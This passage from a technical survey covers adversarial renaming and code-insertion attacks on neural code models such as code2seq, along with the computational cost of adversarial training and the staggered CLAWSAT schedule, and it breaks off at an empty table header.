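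*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) chose new variable names without computing any gradient of the loss, by picking words with long embedding vectors. Renaming one variable this way lowered code2seq's F1 from 42.5 to 31.6, a much larger drop than the gradient-based renaming of Ramakrishnan and colleagues had caused, from 41.4 to 38.9. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new names in *STRATA* repeated one word five times, and code2seq adds up the embeddings of a name's subtokens. When Springer and colleagues used the word only once, F1 on methods with a local variable fell only from 36.9 to 36.2. Most of the extra damage therefore came from allowing longer names, and a gradient search over such names might have found them too.

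### Choosing the site as well as the word

Algorithm 1 picks the site at random. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) treat the site as a second variable to optimise. Their k is the number of sites the attacker may change.

They illustrate the problem with a function of two lines, `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`. It has five sites: the two variables, and three positions where a print statement could go. An attacker with k = 2 might rename `b` to `world` and print the word `set` at the end. To describe such choices, let x_i be the one-hot vector for what now stands at site i. A switch z_i is 1 if the attacker changes the site and 0 if not, and a one-hot vector u_i represents the new word. The changed program then has

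$$x'_i = (1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i\,u_i$$

at each site, and the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{z,\,u}\; L(\theta, x', y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i \le k,\quad z_i \in \{0,1\},\quad u_i \text{ one-hot}$$

All occurrences of a variable share one switch and one word, so the variable is renamed consistently. An empty slot where a new statement can be inserted also counts as a site.

The original problem allows no small steps because each switch is either on or off. Srikant and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting each z_i take any value from 0 to 1 and each u_i be a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A site can now be 30% switched on, with a new name that is 60% `world` and 40% `set`. No real program looks like this, but the network can process the blended vectors and return a gradient, so PGD works again.

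The projection now has to restore the limits on z and u. Suppose a gradient step leaves the weights for three words at 0.9, 0.6 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.25 from each and sets anything negative to zero, which gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, with a sum of 1. The amount to subtract depends on the weights, and the attack finds it by repeatedly halving the search range. The switches need a similar correction when their sum exceeds k. At the end, the attack treats the values as probabilities and draws sites and words from them.

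**Alternating optimisation.** The best site and the best word depend on each other. Joint optimisation updates the choice of sites (z) and the words (u) together in each step, but Srikant and colleagues found that it tends to get stuck at a poor solution. They instead improve the sites while holding the words fixed, then improve the words while holding the sites fixed, and repeat. Each round takes twice the computation, but three rounds were enough, compared with about ten for the joint method.

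**Randomised smoothing.** The loss of a code model is a rugged function of its input, and the gradient at one point may reflect a tiny bump instead of the general slope. Smoothing replaces the loss with an average over small random displacements:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(z, u) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[L(z,\, u + \mu\tau)\bigr]$$

Here L(z, u) is the loss on the program that z and u describe, τ is a random direction of length at most 1, and μ is 0.01. The attack estimates the average from ten random draws. In principle it could displace the switches too, but Srikant and colleagues found that smoothing the words helped most, and they did not displace the switches, to save time.

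In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly predicts `call` for a short Python method with parameters `a` and `ka`. The older search renamed the loop variable `key` to `save`, which didn't change the prediction. With site selection, the attack instead renamed the parameter `a` to `copies`, which also failed. With smoothing, it renamed `a` to `datetime`, and the prediction changed to `create`.

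The main experiments attacked a seq2seq model that predicts names for Python functions, and the appendix repeats them for Java. The table shows attack success rates in percent, counted over subtokens of the predicted name rather than whole names. "Older search" is the baseline, the version of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack that picks a site at random and uses the gradient to choose a word.

| Search | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
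|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older search | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Joint | 23.32 | 41.95 | 23.26 | 33.65 |
| Alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| Joint, smoothed | 23.95 | 48.70 | 26.71 | 38.30 |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

For Python with one site, the full method raises the success rate from 19.87% to 30.25%. Choosing the site accounts for about three points of the increase, and smoothing adds the other seven. For Java with five sites, choosing the sites adds almost nothing and smoothing adds seven points. Going by these figures, the older search seems to have lost more through poor words than through poor sites, although the paper stresses that both matter. Extra iterations did not help the older search.

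The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Srikant and colleagues describe their baseline as perturbing one site picked at random. Algorithm 1 with k = 1 also picks its site at random, but it tries all eight transformations and keeps the worst result. If the baseline skipped that comparison, part of the gain comes from using a weaker baseline. The new attack also uses only six of the eight transformations. Srikant and colleagues dropped loop unrolling and try/catch blocks because of their "negligible effect", although try/catch blocks had lowered seq2seq's F1 by 9.4 points in the Java tests of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, more than any other single transformation.

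Changing more sites helps the attacker, with diminishing returns. The success rate against the Python model rose from 30% with one site to about 50% with five and 60% with twenty. When Srikant and colleagues masked variable and parameter names in both the training and the test data, attacks on five sites succeeded about as often as before, presumably because the attacker could still use fields, printed messages and dead code.

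Later work on pre-trained models supports the view that location matters. Du and colleagues varied which identifiers an attack could replace, and many attacks succeeded with just one replacement. In clone detection, names inside `for`, `if` and `try` statements were the most vulnerable. These attacks pick names without using gradients. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025), by Wen, Hu and colleagues, makes a larger comparison of gradient-free attacks, in which the best combination of search methods beat ALERT by up to 22.57%.

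### Do random changes do any damage?

In the same experiments, Srikant and colleagues found that choosing both the site and the word at random had no effect, with an attack success rate of 0.00% and an F1 of 100.00, whether the attacker changed one site or five, in both Python and Java. But in the tests of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, dead code with a random name lowered seq2seq's F1 by 4.0 points.

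The choice of test programs explains part of the difference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the whole test set, on which seq2seq had an F1 of only 37.8, so most of its predictions were wrong or partly wrong. Srikant and colleagues kept only programs whose names the model had predicted perfectly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. Correct predictions are much more stable. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) applied behavior-preserving edits without searching for ones that would mislead the model. Between 9% and 36% of code2seq's correct predictions changed, depending on the edit and the dataset, compared with 47% to 63% of its wrong ones. A partly correct name can still lose the subtokens it had right, which lowers F1 on the whole test set but does not affect a sample of perfect predictions.

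The type of edit matters as well. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that renaming a variable at random lowered seq2seq's score by only 0.3 points, so the average effect will be small if most random sites are variables. The effect also varies between models. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, a random one-word renaming raised the F1 of a code2seq model trained on the smallest Java dataset from 36.9 to 38.1. The same renaming lowered the score of a model trained on the largest dataset from 60.8 to 53.6, perhaps because that model had learned to rely more on names.

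Another difference is how many tries the random attacker gets. If a random edit has a 5% chance of spoiling a prediction, an attacker who makes eight independent tries and keeps the worst will succeed about 34% of the time. The combined adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues benefits from this because it keeps the worst of eight transformations. The random baseline of Yefet and colleagues also benefits, because it had as many tries as DAMP. It changed 66% of code2vec's correct predictions, compared with DAMP's 94%. Six independent tries that each succeed about 16% of the time would give roughly 66%, and 16% is well within the range for single unsearched edits to code2seq. Repeated tries cannot explain the 4.0 points for dead code, because that test allowed no choice between transformations.

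None of this explains a rate of exactly zero. Yefet and colleagues also tested only on correct predictions, and random names did a lot of damage there. Even a neutral name can change a prediction. In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, renaming `other` to `var0` changed code2vec's prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`. Up to five random edits in each of some 5,000 programs would be very unlikely to leave every subtoken unchanged. A peculiarity in how the random programs were selected or built seems a more likely cause, though the paper doesn't explain the result. Random edits probably do modest damage on a single try and considerably more when the attacker keeps the worst of several, but a searched edit still clearly does more damage.

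### Training against the stronger search

A better attack helps a defender if it also improves the inner maximisation during training. Srikant and colleagues trained the Python seq2seq model in three ways: normally, with adversarial examples from the older search, and with adversarial examples from the alternating, smoothed search. They then attacked each model at one site. The table again gives attack success rates in percent.

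| Training | Older search attacks | Alternating search attacks | Alternating, smoothed search attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Adversarial, older search | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Adversarial, alternating and smoothed | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

The strongest attack's success rate falls from 30.25% to 19.11% after training with the older search, and to 13.75% after training with the new one. Training with the new search gives better protection against all three attacks, including the older search itself. This is consistent with the min-max objective, since training with a closer approximation to the worst case should reduce the worst-case loss further.

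The middle row is more surprising. Training with the older search lowered that search's success rate by less than two points, but lowered the stronger, smoothed attack's by eleven. By contrast, training with a weak search did not help against a strong one in Mądry and colleagues' image experiments. One possible explanation, which this experiment did not test, is that the smoothed attack's extra successes depended on weak spots that almost any adversarial training removes, while the remaining failures are programs that the model gets wrong after just a small change at a random site.

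The evidence for the new trainer comes from one model, one language and attacks on a single site. Srikant and colleagues do not report the clean F1 of the retrained models, so the extra robustness may have reduced accuracy on unmodified code. Still, a five-point advantage over the older search under the strongest attack is large compared with the rates themselves. This is a reasonable argument for putting more effort into each search, provided there is enough compute to repeat it as the weights change.

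## The training loop and the cost of regenerating examples

Min-max training searches for adversarial examples inside the training loop. Each program needs its own search, and later weight updates can make the result out of date. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the direct approach "wildly inefficient" and take several shortcuts. Most of these reduce the amount of searching, but storing sketches in advance mainly avoids repeated calls to outside software.

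### One training step

The example below follows one full training step, with eight transformations and k = 1, for a Java method that sums an array and begins with `int sum(int[] a)`.

1. A parser turns the method's text into an AST.
2. A transformation tool rewrites the tree in eight ways. Each result is a sketch, such as the method with a hole wherever the parameter `a` stood.
3. A converter puts each sketch into the model's input format (subtokens for seq2seq, tree paths for code2seq), with a placeholder token in every hole.
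4. The network processes each sketch, and one gradient computation picks a word for each hole.
5. The network processes the eight finished programs, and the trainer keeps the one with the highest loss.
6. The trainer updates the weights, using both the original program and the altered one it kept.

Steps 1 to 5 carry out Algorithm 1, and step 6 is the outer minimisation. The first three steps need program-analysis software outside the network, including separate path extractors for Java and Python for code2seq. Gradients cannot pass through this software. The trainer also can't apply a transformation directly to the model's input, because a flat series of subtokens doesn't contain the program's tree and a sample of paths may omit whole parts of the program. A direct implementation therefore has to pause training at every batch to run this software and convert the results.

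For step 6, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a composite loss. If x̃ is the altered program, the trainer minimises

$$\lambda\,L(w,x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,L(w,\tilde{x},y), \qquad \lambda = 0.4$$

so the altered program has 60% of the weight and the original 40%. The pure min-max objective corresponds to λ = 0. In theory it needs no separate clean term if the adversary may also leave a program unchanged, since the worst-case loss is then never lower than the clean loss. But a model trained only on altered programs would rarely see ordinary code, which is most of what it has to handle in use. Including the original costs one more pass through the network per program.

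A weak search also lowers the composite loss used in training. In the earlier invented example, the loss was 0.5 on the original program. The search found the name `get`, with a loss of 0.9, but missed `file`, with a loss of 2.3. The composite loss is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. With `file`, it would have been 1.58, and the update would have trained the model on the name that it handles worse.

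### Why the examples go stale

A sketch depends only on the program, so it stays valid throughout training, but the words chosen to fill its holes depend on the model's weights. Suppose the trainer stores the version with `get` and keeps training on it. The loss on that version might fall from 0.9 to 0.4, below the original program's starting loss of 0.5, while the loss with `file` stays near 2.3. Further training on the stored version would then do little for robustness. A new search would use the current gradient and might find `file`.

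The choice of transformation becomes outdated in the same way. Once the model is robust to added try/catch blocks, an extra print statement may be the edit that increases its loss most.

To follow the objective closely, the trainer would search for new adversarial examples before every update. With 150,000 programs and batches of 32, an epoch contains about 4,700 updates, so an example generated at the start of an epoch may be used after the weights have changed thousands of times. Jia and colleagues later treated the refresh interval τ as a setting to tune, because it affects both accuracy and the amount of computation.

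### Measured times and an estimate

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give timings for code2seq on 20,000 programs with ten variants of each, or 200,000 in total. Transforming the programs took 10 minutes, filling the holes took 120, and evaluating the model on the results took 60. They cut each training set to 150,000 examples, which makes 1.2 million sketches at eight per program.

The last column of the table is an estimate that applies the measured rates to a training set of this size.

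| Stage | Measured time for 200,000 variants | Variants per minute | Estimated time for 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform the programs | 10 minutes | 20,000 | 1 hour, once |
| Fill the holes | 120 minutes | 1,667 | 12 hours per refresh |
| Evaluate the results | 60 minutes | 3,333 | at most about 6 hours per refresh |

Code2seq trains for 20 epochs, so refreshing the examples every second epoch means ten refreshes. Filling the holes would then take 120 hours, and the transformations would take one hour. At the same rates, the roughly 500,000 Java methods in one of the datasets that Jia and colleagues used would need 40 hours per refresh.

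The estimate is probably somewhat high. The timed variants each contained five changes, while training uses one. Programs with five changes tend to be longer. They also have more holes, but this matters less because one gradient computation covers all the holes in a sketch. Unrolling a loop leaves no hole, which reduces the 12 hours to 10.5. The evaluation time is an upper limit for step 5, because computing F1 requires the model to generate a name, while comparing losses only requires it to score the correct one.

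*A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (2021) reports that code2seq took four days to train on its original dataset with default settings. The data and hardware differ, but five days of filling holes would be a large addition to a job of that length. The paper also reports results for fixed-set retraining, where the slowest search took about ten hours per model on average. Because the adversarial examples had enlarged the dataset, retraining took longer than the original training, at eight days instead of four for code2seq, six instead of four for code2vec, and four instead of three for CodeBERT. Running the search ten times would have taken about 100 hours per model, close to the estimate above.

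### What each shortcut saves

The next table shows the number of gradient computations needed for 150,000 programs as shortcuts are added one at a time. Each gradient computation is one forward and one backward pass through the network. The table starts with a full search over five-step sequences that takes seven gradient steps per sketch, the number Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR10.

| Training scheme | Gradient computations per epoch to fill holes | Sketches the tool must build |
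|---|---|---|
| Full search, k = 5, seven gradient steps | 34.4 billion | 4.9 billion every epoch |
| … with stored sketches | 34.4 billion | 4.9 billion once |
| … and k = 1 | 8.4 million | 1.2 million once |
| … and a single gradient step | 1.2 million | 1.2 million once |
| … and a refresh every second epoch | 0.6 million on average | 1.2 million once |
| … and one transformation per batch | 0.6 million on average | 1.2 million once |

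For simplicity, the counts treat a sketch without holes like any other.

Storing the sketches lets the tool run once before training instead of in every training step, but it doesn't reduce the number of gradient computations. In the estimate, this saves nine hours over ten refreshes, which is modest next to the 120 hours for filling holes. The practical benefit is larger, since training no longer has to wait for a parser at every batch.

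Storage also makes the tool's random choices permanent. If the tool picked `total` as the local variable to rename in some method, the hole stays there in every epoch, and the adversary never tries renaming the method's other variables. Building a few versions of each renaming sketch would reduce this problem, but each extra version needs its own attack at every refresh.

Training with k = 1 saves by far the most time, because it reduces the number of sequences from 32,768 to eight. At the measured rates, building every five-step sketch for 150,000 programs would take about 171 days, and filling the holes would take 5.6 years per refresh. Storing the sketches in advance is therefore feasible only because k is small.

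Training on longer sequences wouldn't require trying every one. The timing run used ten five-change variants per program, and training on the same number would take about 15 hours per refresh, only three hours more than k = 1. The choice is between covering all the single transformations and sampling a tiny fraction of the longer sequences. With k = 1, the model never trains on combinations, such as an unrolled loop plus a new print statement, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that it still becomes more robust to longer sequences.

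Taking a single gradient step reduces the work sevenfold compared with the image recipe, but the search cannot correct itself. With another step, it could place `get` in the hole, compute a new gradient there and perhaps switch to `file`. The alternating, smoothed search of Srikant and colleagues gave better protection in training but requires more computation. Three rounds with ten random draws each take roughly 30 to 60 gradient computations per program, compared with eight for the single-step search over all the transformations.

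Refreshing the adversarial examples every second epoch instead of every epoch halves the number of attacks, and the trainer uses each altered program twice. The examples also become more stale, because the model's weights have more time to move away from the values used to generate them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues refreshed the examples every one or two epochs.

Choosing one transformation per batch saves no attacks either. The trainer still has to fill the holes in all eight versions of the batch before it can compare them. This shortcut makes the bookkeeping simpler, because all the altered programs in a batch come from the same stored set, but it weakens the adversary. Here is an example with invented losses for a batch of three programs and two transformations:

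| Program | Loss with a print statement | Loss with try/catch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1.20 | 1.17 |

The print statement has the higher average, so the model trains on it for all three programs, with an average loss of 1.20. Choosing the worst edit for each program separately would give (2.0 + 1.8 + 1.0)/3 = 1.60. Program B is the main casualty, because the model trains on an edit that it already handles well. In general, for a batch of n programs and a set of transformations 𝒯,

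$$\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L_i(t)$$

where L_i(t) is the loss on program i after transformation t, with its holes filled.

This way of choosing also favours transformations that apply to every method. In a typical batch, most methods have no `while` loop, so unrolling leaves them unchanged and the average loss after unrolling stays close to the clean loss. The model will rarely train on unrolled loops, even if unrolling increases the loss most for the few methods that have one.

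### How this compares with images

Adversarial training on images with K steps of PGD computes K gradients to find the altered image and one more to update the weights. Each training step therefore takes K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, as *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) explains. With seven PGD steps, each image requires eight gradient computations.

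For code with k = 1 and a refresh every epoch, the trainer computes ten gradients per program: eight to fill holes and two for the composite loss. With a refresh every second epoch, the average is six. Comparing the losses adds some forward passes, which take less compute than gradients. By this count, the method takes about as much compute for code as for images, and the extra work for code comes mainly from parsing, transforming and converting programs.

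Generating an adversarial example is easier to parallelize for code than for images. PGD has to take its steps in order, because each step starts from the altered image that the previous one produced. The eight sketches of a program don't depend on one another, so eight processors could work on them at the same time. At best, that would reduce the estimated 12 hours per refresh to an hour and a half, although the total computation would be the same.

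Researchers working on images looked for ways to avoid the repeated steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point among the permitted images instead of from the original. An epoch then costs about as much as two ordinary epochs. These are some of their results on CIFAR10, with accuracy measured under a strong PGD attack:

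| Training method | Time in minutes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, as reported in 2017 | 4,966 | 45.8% |
| Seven-step PGD, faster training recipe | 68.8 | 50.7% |
| One step from a random start | 12.2 | 46.1% |
| One step from the original image | 12.4 | 0.0% |
| One step from a random start, step too large | 12.1 | 0.0% |

Most of the drop from 4,966 minutes comes from the faster recipe's general techniques, such as varying the learning rate in cycles and computing with lower-precision numbers, and from the 2017 figure's use of a different network, rather than from the change in attack. When both use the faster recipe, training with a single attack step takes less than a fifth as long as training with seven, and robust accuracy is 4.6 points lower.

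The last two rows are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the single-step attack it trains on but has no resistance to PGD. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) describes robustness to PGD falling to 0% within a single epoch. According to the same paper, some of the remedies take so much extra computation that single-step training loses its advantage.

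Ramakrishnan and colleagues also use a single gradient step for code, so their models could in principle overfit in the same way, and a test with the same single-step search would not reveal it. The results of Srikant and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. The model they trained with the older search was also more robust to their stronger search, and it showed no collapse like the one in the image experiments.

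The closest equivalent for code of Wong and colleagues' method would be to draw one transformation at random for each program and fill its holes with a single gradient step. This would reduce the gradient computations per epoch from 1.2 million to 150,000, which would take about an hour and a half at the measured rate. The trainer would no longer compare transformations, but over many epochs it would still apply most of them to each program.

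### Training times in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements suggest that attack steps take less time than a count of gradient computations would imply. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports timings for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on one Nvidia RTX 4090D graphics processor. An ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20-step PGD took 123.85 seconds, which is 6.4 times as long, compared with the 21 times expected from the count. Each attack step added about 5.2 seconds, or 27% of an ordinary epoch. One likely reason is that an attack needs only the gradient for the input, not the gradients for all the weights.

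*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models the time per epoch as a fixed amount plus an amount for each PGD step. Its figures imply that ordinary training takes roughly 5.5 seconds per epoch and that each step adds 2.6 seconds, a little under half as much. Its proposed alternative, which never computes a gradient for the input, takes 12.7 seconds per epoch. This is faster than PGD with three or more steps but slower than single-step methods.

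Starting the attacks later also saves time. *Ignition Phase* replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones, which shortens training by 8% to 25%. In the code2seq estimate, ordinary training for the first six of the 20 epochs would remove three of the ten refreshes and save 36 hours. Adversarial examples from those epochs are the most likely to go stale, since weights usually change fastest early in training. An experiment would be needed to show whether a code model trained this way is equally robust.

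Researchers who train models on natural-language text, which is also discrete, have to limit computation too. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models that score passages, for example to rank search results. One of their attacks uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens, much as the attacks on code choose names. Their combined method also takes one PGD step on the embeddings. For each passage, they draw one kind of edit at random instead of trying them all, which saves computation in the same way as drawing one program transformation at random.

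Recent work on code models has reduced computation in other ways. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) uses fixed-set retraining and attacks only a random 10% of the training programs. Attacking 10% at each refresh in min-max training would cut the estimated 12 hours to 1.2, but most programs would have no adversarial version in a given epoch. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attack inside the training loop and runs it on a single RTX 4090. It takes three PGD steps on identifier embeddings and never converts the result back into a real name. For 150,000 programs, that would be 450,000 gradient computations per epoch.

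*CodeFort* (2024), a study of robust training for models that write code, left out adversarial training because of the computation it would need. It cites CodeAttack, an existing attack that needs at least one forward pass for each input token, so producing one adversarial example from an input that fills a typical 4,096-token window takes at least 4,096 passes.

This figure reflects the choice of attack more than the computation that min-max training generally requires. A gradient-based search such as Algorithm 1 with k = 1 needs eight gradient computations and eight forward passes per program, regardless of the program's length, although each pass takes longer on a longer program. That is a few hundred times fewer passes than *CodeFort* assumes, but it still adds a lot of computation to fine-tuning a model with billions of weights.

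## How often to regenerate: the staggered schedule

Regenerating adversarial examples less often saves computation, and in experiments by Jia and colleagues it also gave better results. Attacking the model in a separate pass after each ordinary epoch produced higher clean and adversarial F1 than attacking it at every batch, although one would expect less frequent attacks to make the model less robust. Their method for training pre-trained code models, CLAWSAT, combines a pre-training method, CLAW, with a fine-tuning schedule, staggered adversarial training (SAT). Most of the improvement comes from the fine-tuning, but it is less clear why the schedule works.

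### Pre-training with adversarial views

CLAW builds on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels. The encoder is the part of the network that turns a program into a list of numbers, called its representation. Contrastive learning makes altered copies of each program, called views, and trains the encoder to give similar representations to views of the same program and dissimilar ones to views of different programs.

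*Contrastive Code Representation Learning* applies this idea to code with a method called ContraCode. A compiler that rewrites source code generates the views, and the network is trained to pick them out from many programs that do something else. On a clone detection test with adversarially edited programs, ContraCode beat RoBERTa, a model pre-trained to reconstruct tokens from their context, by 39% on AUROC, which measures how well a model separates true clones from other pairs.

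ContraCode applies its transformations at random. CLAW adds a view chosen to be difficult. From a program P it makes a random view t_rand(P), with a random word at the changed site, and an adversarial view t_adv(P), with a word found by gradient search. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta;\,P,\,t_{\text{rand}}(P))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta;\,t_{\text{rand}}(P),\,t_{\text{adv}}(P))\bigr], \qquad t_{\text{adv}}(P)=\arg\max_{P'}\;\ell(\theta;\,P,\,P')$$

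where θ stands for the encoder's weights and P′ ranges over the permitted variants of P. For two programs with representations z₁ and z₂, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/T\bigr)}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/T\bigr)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. 𝒩(i) contains everything in the batch except program i, and T is a positive constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

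A difficult view is useful because it leaves the encoder more to learn, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose T is 0.1 and the batch contains one unrelated program, which has a similarity of 0.3 to both members of the pair. If the random view has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.0025, so the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from it. If the adversarial view has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.127, which is about fifty times higher.

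The search needs no label because it attacks the representation instead of a prediction. The objective differs slightly from the min-max form because the search maximises the loss between P and its variant, while the encoder minimises the loss between that variant and the *random* view. Jia and colleagues therefore describe it as bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. For every batch, they run the search with the encoder fixed and then update the encoder. They use the same six transformations as Srikant and colleagues and change one randomly chosen site.

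To test the pre-training separately, Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the part of the network that produces the output. On Python code, CLAW's adversarial F1 was 4.38 points higher than ContraCode's, although both models were weak. CLAW scored 25.45 on clean programs and 19.05 under attack.

They also took 100 test programs and found the training program with the closest representation to each, before and after an attack. The closest program stayed the same for 68% of the test programs with CLAW and for 57% with ContraCode. This supports the same conclusion, but a gap of 11 programs in a sample of 100 could be partly chance.

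### The schedule and the number of attacks

After pre-training, fine-tuning adjusts the whole network on labelled data. The ordinary objective is to minimise the task's loss, starting from the pre-trained weights. SAT adds an adversarial pass after every τ-th epoch:

```text
for each epoch e:
    for each batch B:
        update the weights on B
    if e is a multiple of τ:
        for each batch B:
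            attack the current model to turn B into B'
            update the weights on B'
```

Over a long run, with τ a whole number, this roughly minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(w,x,y) + \frac{1}{\tau}\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^k} L(w,q(x),y)\right]$$

because the model trains on each original program τ times for every time it trains on an altered version. At τ = 1, the two losses have equal weight. That is close to the composite loss of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which gives the original program 40% of the weight, although SAT trains on the two kinds of program in separate passes.

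SAT generates adversarial examples immediately before training on them, and between attacks it trains only on unmodified programs. A larger refresh interval τ therefore reduces the number of adversarial examples without making them older. In the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a longer interval does make the examples older, because training keeps using the stored ones until the next refresh.

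Jia and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs, using about 200,000 methods for the Python tasks. The table shows the number of attacks each schedule would need.

| Schedule | Attacks per program | Total attacks | Clean passes | Adversarial passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Attack at every batch | 10 | 2.0 million | not stated | 10 |
| SAT, τ = 1 | 10 | 2.0 million | 10 | 10 |
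| SAT, τ = 2 | 5 | 1.0 million | 10 | 5 |
| SAT, τ = 5 | 2 | 0.4 million | 10 | 2 |
| SAT, τ = 10 | 1 | 0.2 million | 10 | 1 |

At τ = 1, SAT attacks every program once per epoch, as often as a method that attacks each batch when it comes up. It saves no attacks until τ = 2, and at τ = 1 it may take more computation overall because of the separate clean pass.

For large τ, the timing also depends on whether the program numbers epochs from 0 or 1. With τ = 10, the single adversarial pass comes in the last epoch if numbering starts at 1. If it starts at 0, the pass comes in the first epoch, and nine epochs of ordinary training follow, during which the model could lose much of the robustness it gained.

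Jia and colleagues varied τ up to 10 on the task they call code summarisation. They found a "sweet spot" at τ = 1, where both clean and adversarial F1 were higher than with an attack at every batch. The setting they recommend therefore saves no attacks. They list their hardware (four Nvidia V100 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each) but no training times, so the experiments don't show how much time a larger τ would save.

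The baseline's schedule is also unclear. Jia and colleagues label standard adversarial training as τ = 0.1 and explain that values below 1 mean an attack at every batch. The algorithm as printed cannot express this. It would give τ = 0.1 the same schedule as τ = 1, because every whole number is a multiple of both. A value of 0.1 could also mean ten rounds of attacks per epoch, in which case SAT would need a tenth as many.

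The guide to the released code, *CLAW SAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022), does not explain the setting. It lists 5 epochs for the adversarial training script, while the paper gives 10 for all fine-tuning. The paper attributes its baseline to Ramakrishnan and colleagues and, through them, to Mądry and colleagues, but the two methods differ in whether they also train on unmodified examples.

ATTA, a method developed at the University of Michigan, also saves computation. It builds on the changes found in earlier epochs instead of starting from scratch, because an adversarial example often still works one epoch later. A similar approach for code could start each search from the word that the previous search chose, so that several short searches spread over training replace one longer search.

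### How much the two parts contribute

The main experiments use a seq2seq model built from LSTMs, networks that process tokens one at a time and carry information forward. Jia and colleagues say that summarisation produces an English description of the code. But the released software builds on that of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, so the target is probably the method's name, as in the earlier experiments.

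The table gives clean F1 and then adversarial F1 for Python summarisation, arranged by type of pre-training and type of fine-tuning.

| Pre-training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attack at every batch | SAT, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.33 / 26.16 | 33.03 / 32.20 | not tested |
| ContraCode | 36.28 / 28.97 | 32.80 / 32.39 *or* 35.88 / 31.29 | 41.01 / 39.80 |
| CLAW | 36.57 / 29.97 | 32.97 / 32.65 | 42.12 / 40.70 |

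Without pre-training, standard adversarial training raises adversarial F1 by six points and lowers clean F1 by 0.3. CLAWSAT improves on the ordinary supervised model by 8.8 points on clean programs and 14.5 under attack. It also beats ordinary fine-tuning of the same pre-trained encoder by 5.5 points on clean programs, which is unusual because researchers generally expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy somewhat.

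Most of this improvement does not depend on the adversarial views. ContraCode, which has none, reaches a clean F1 of 41.01 and an adversarial F1 of 39.80 with the same schedule. Replacing it with CLAW adds 1.1 and 0.9 points, respectively. These gains exceed the variation between the five runs of each experiment, but they are small compared with the effect of the schedule. With CLAW pre-training, moving from an attack at every batch to SAT adds 9.2 points on clean programs and 8.1 under attack.

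Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the allowed transformations. They allowed only renaming and other replacements, only inserted statements, or both, and chose these separately for pre-training and fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning attacks only inserted statements, adversarial F1 was about 35. When they could replace names, it was between 39.8 and 40.8. Varying the pre-training transformations changed the score by less than a point. Two of the nine settings have the same pair of scores, which may be a copying error.

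The paper reports two results for ContraCode with an attack at every batch, so the table includes both. One of the paper's tables lists 32.80 and 32.39, and another lists 35.88 and 31.29. The Java results for the same model are identical in both tables. The three-point gap in clean F1 is far larger than the variation between runs (about 0.2), so it probably reflects an error or an unstated change in set-up. The schedule's advantage for ContraCode is 8.2 points of clean F1 by the first result and 5.1 by the second. In either case, the schedule contributes much more than the adversarial views.

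The effect is also much smaller outside Python summarisation. The next table shows CLAW with each kind of fine-tuning on the other tasks. In code completion, the model predicts the next six tokens. The last row repeats Python summarisation with a transformer that has six layers to process the input and six to produce the output.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attack at every batch | SAT, τ = 1 |
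|---|---|---|---|
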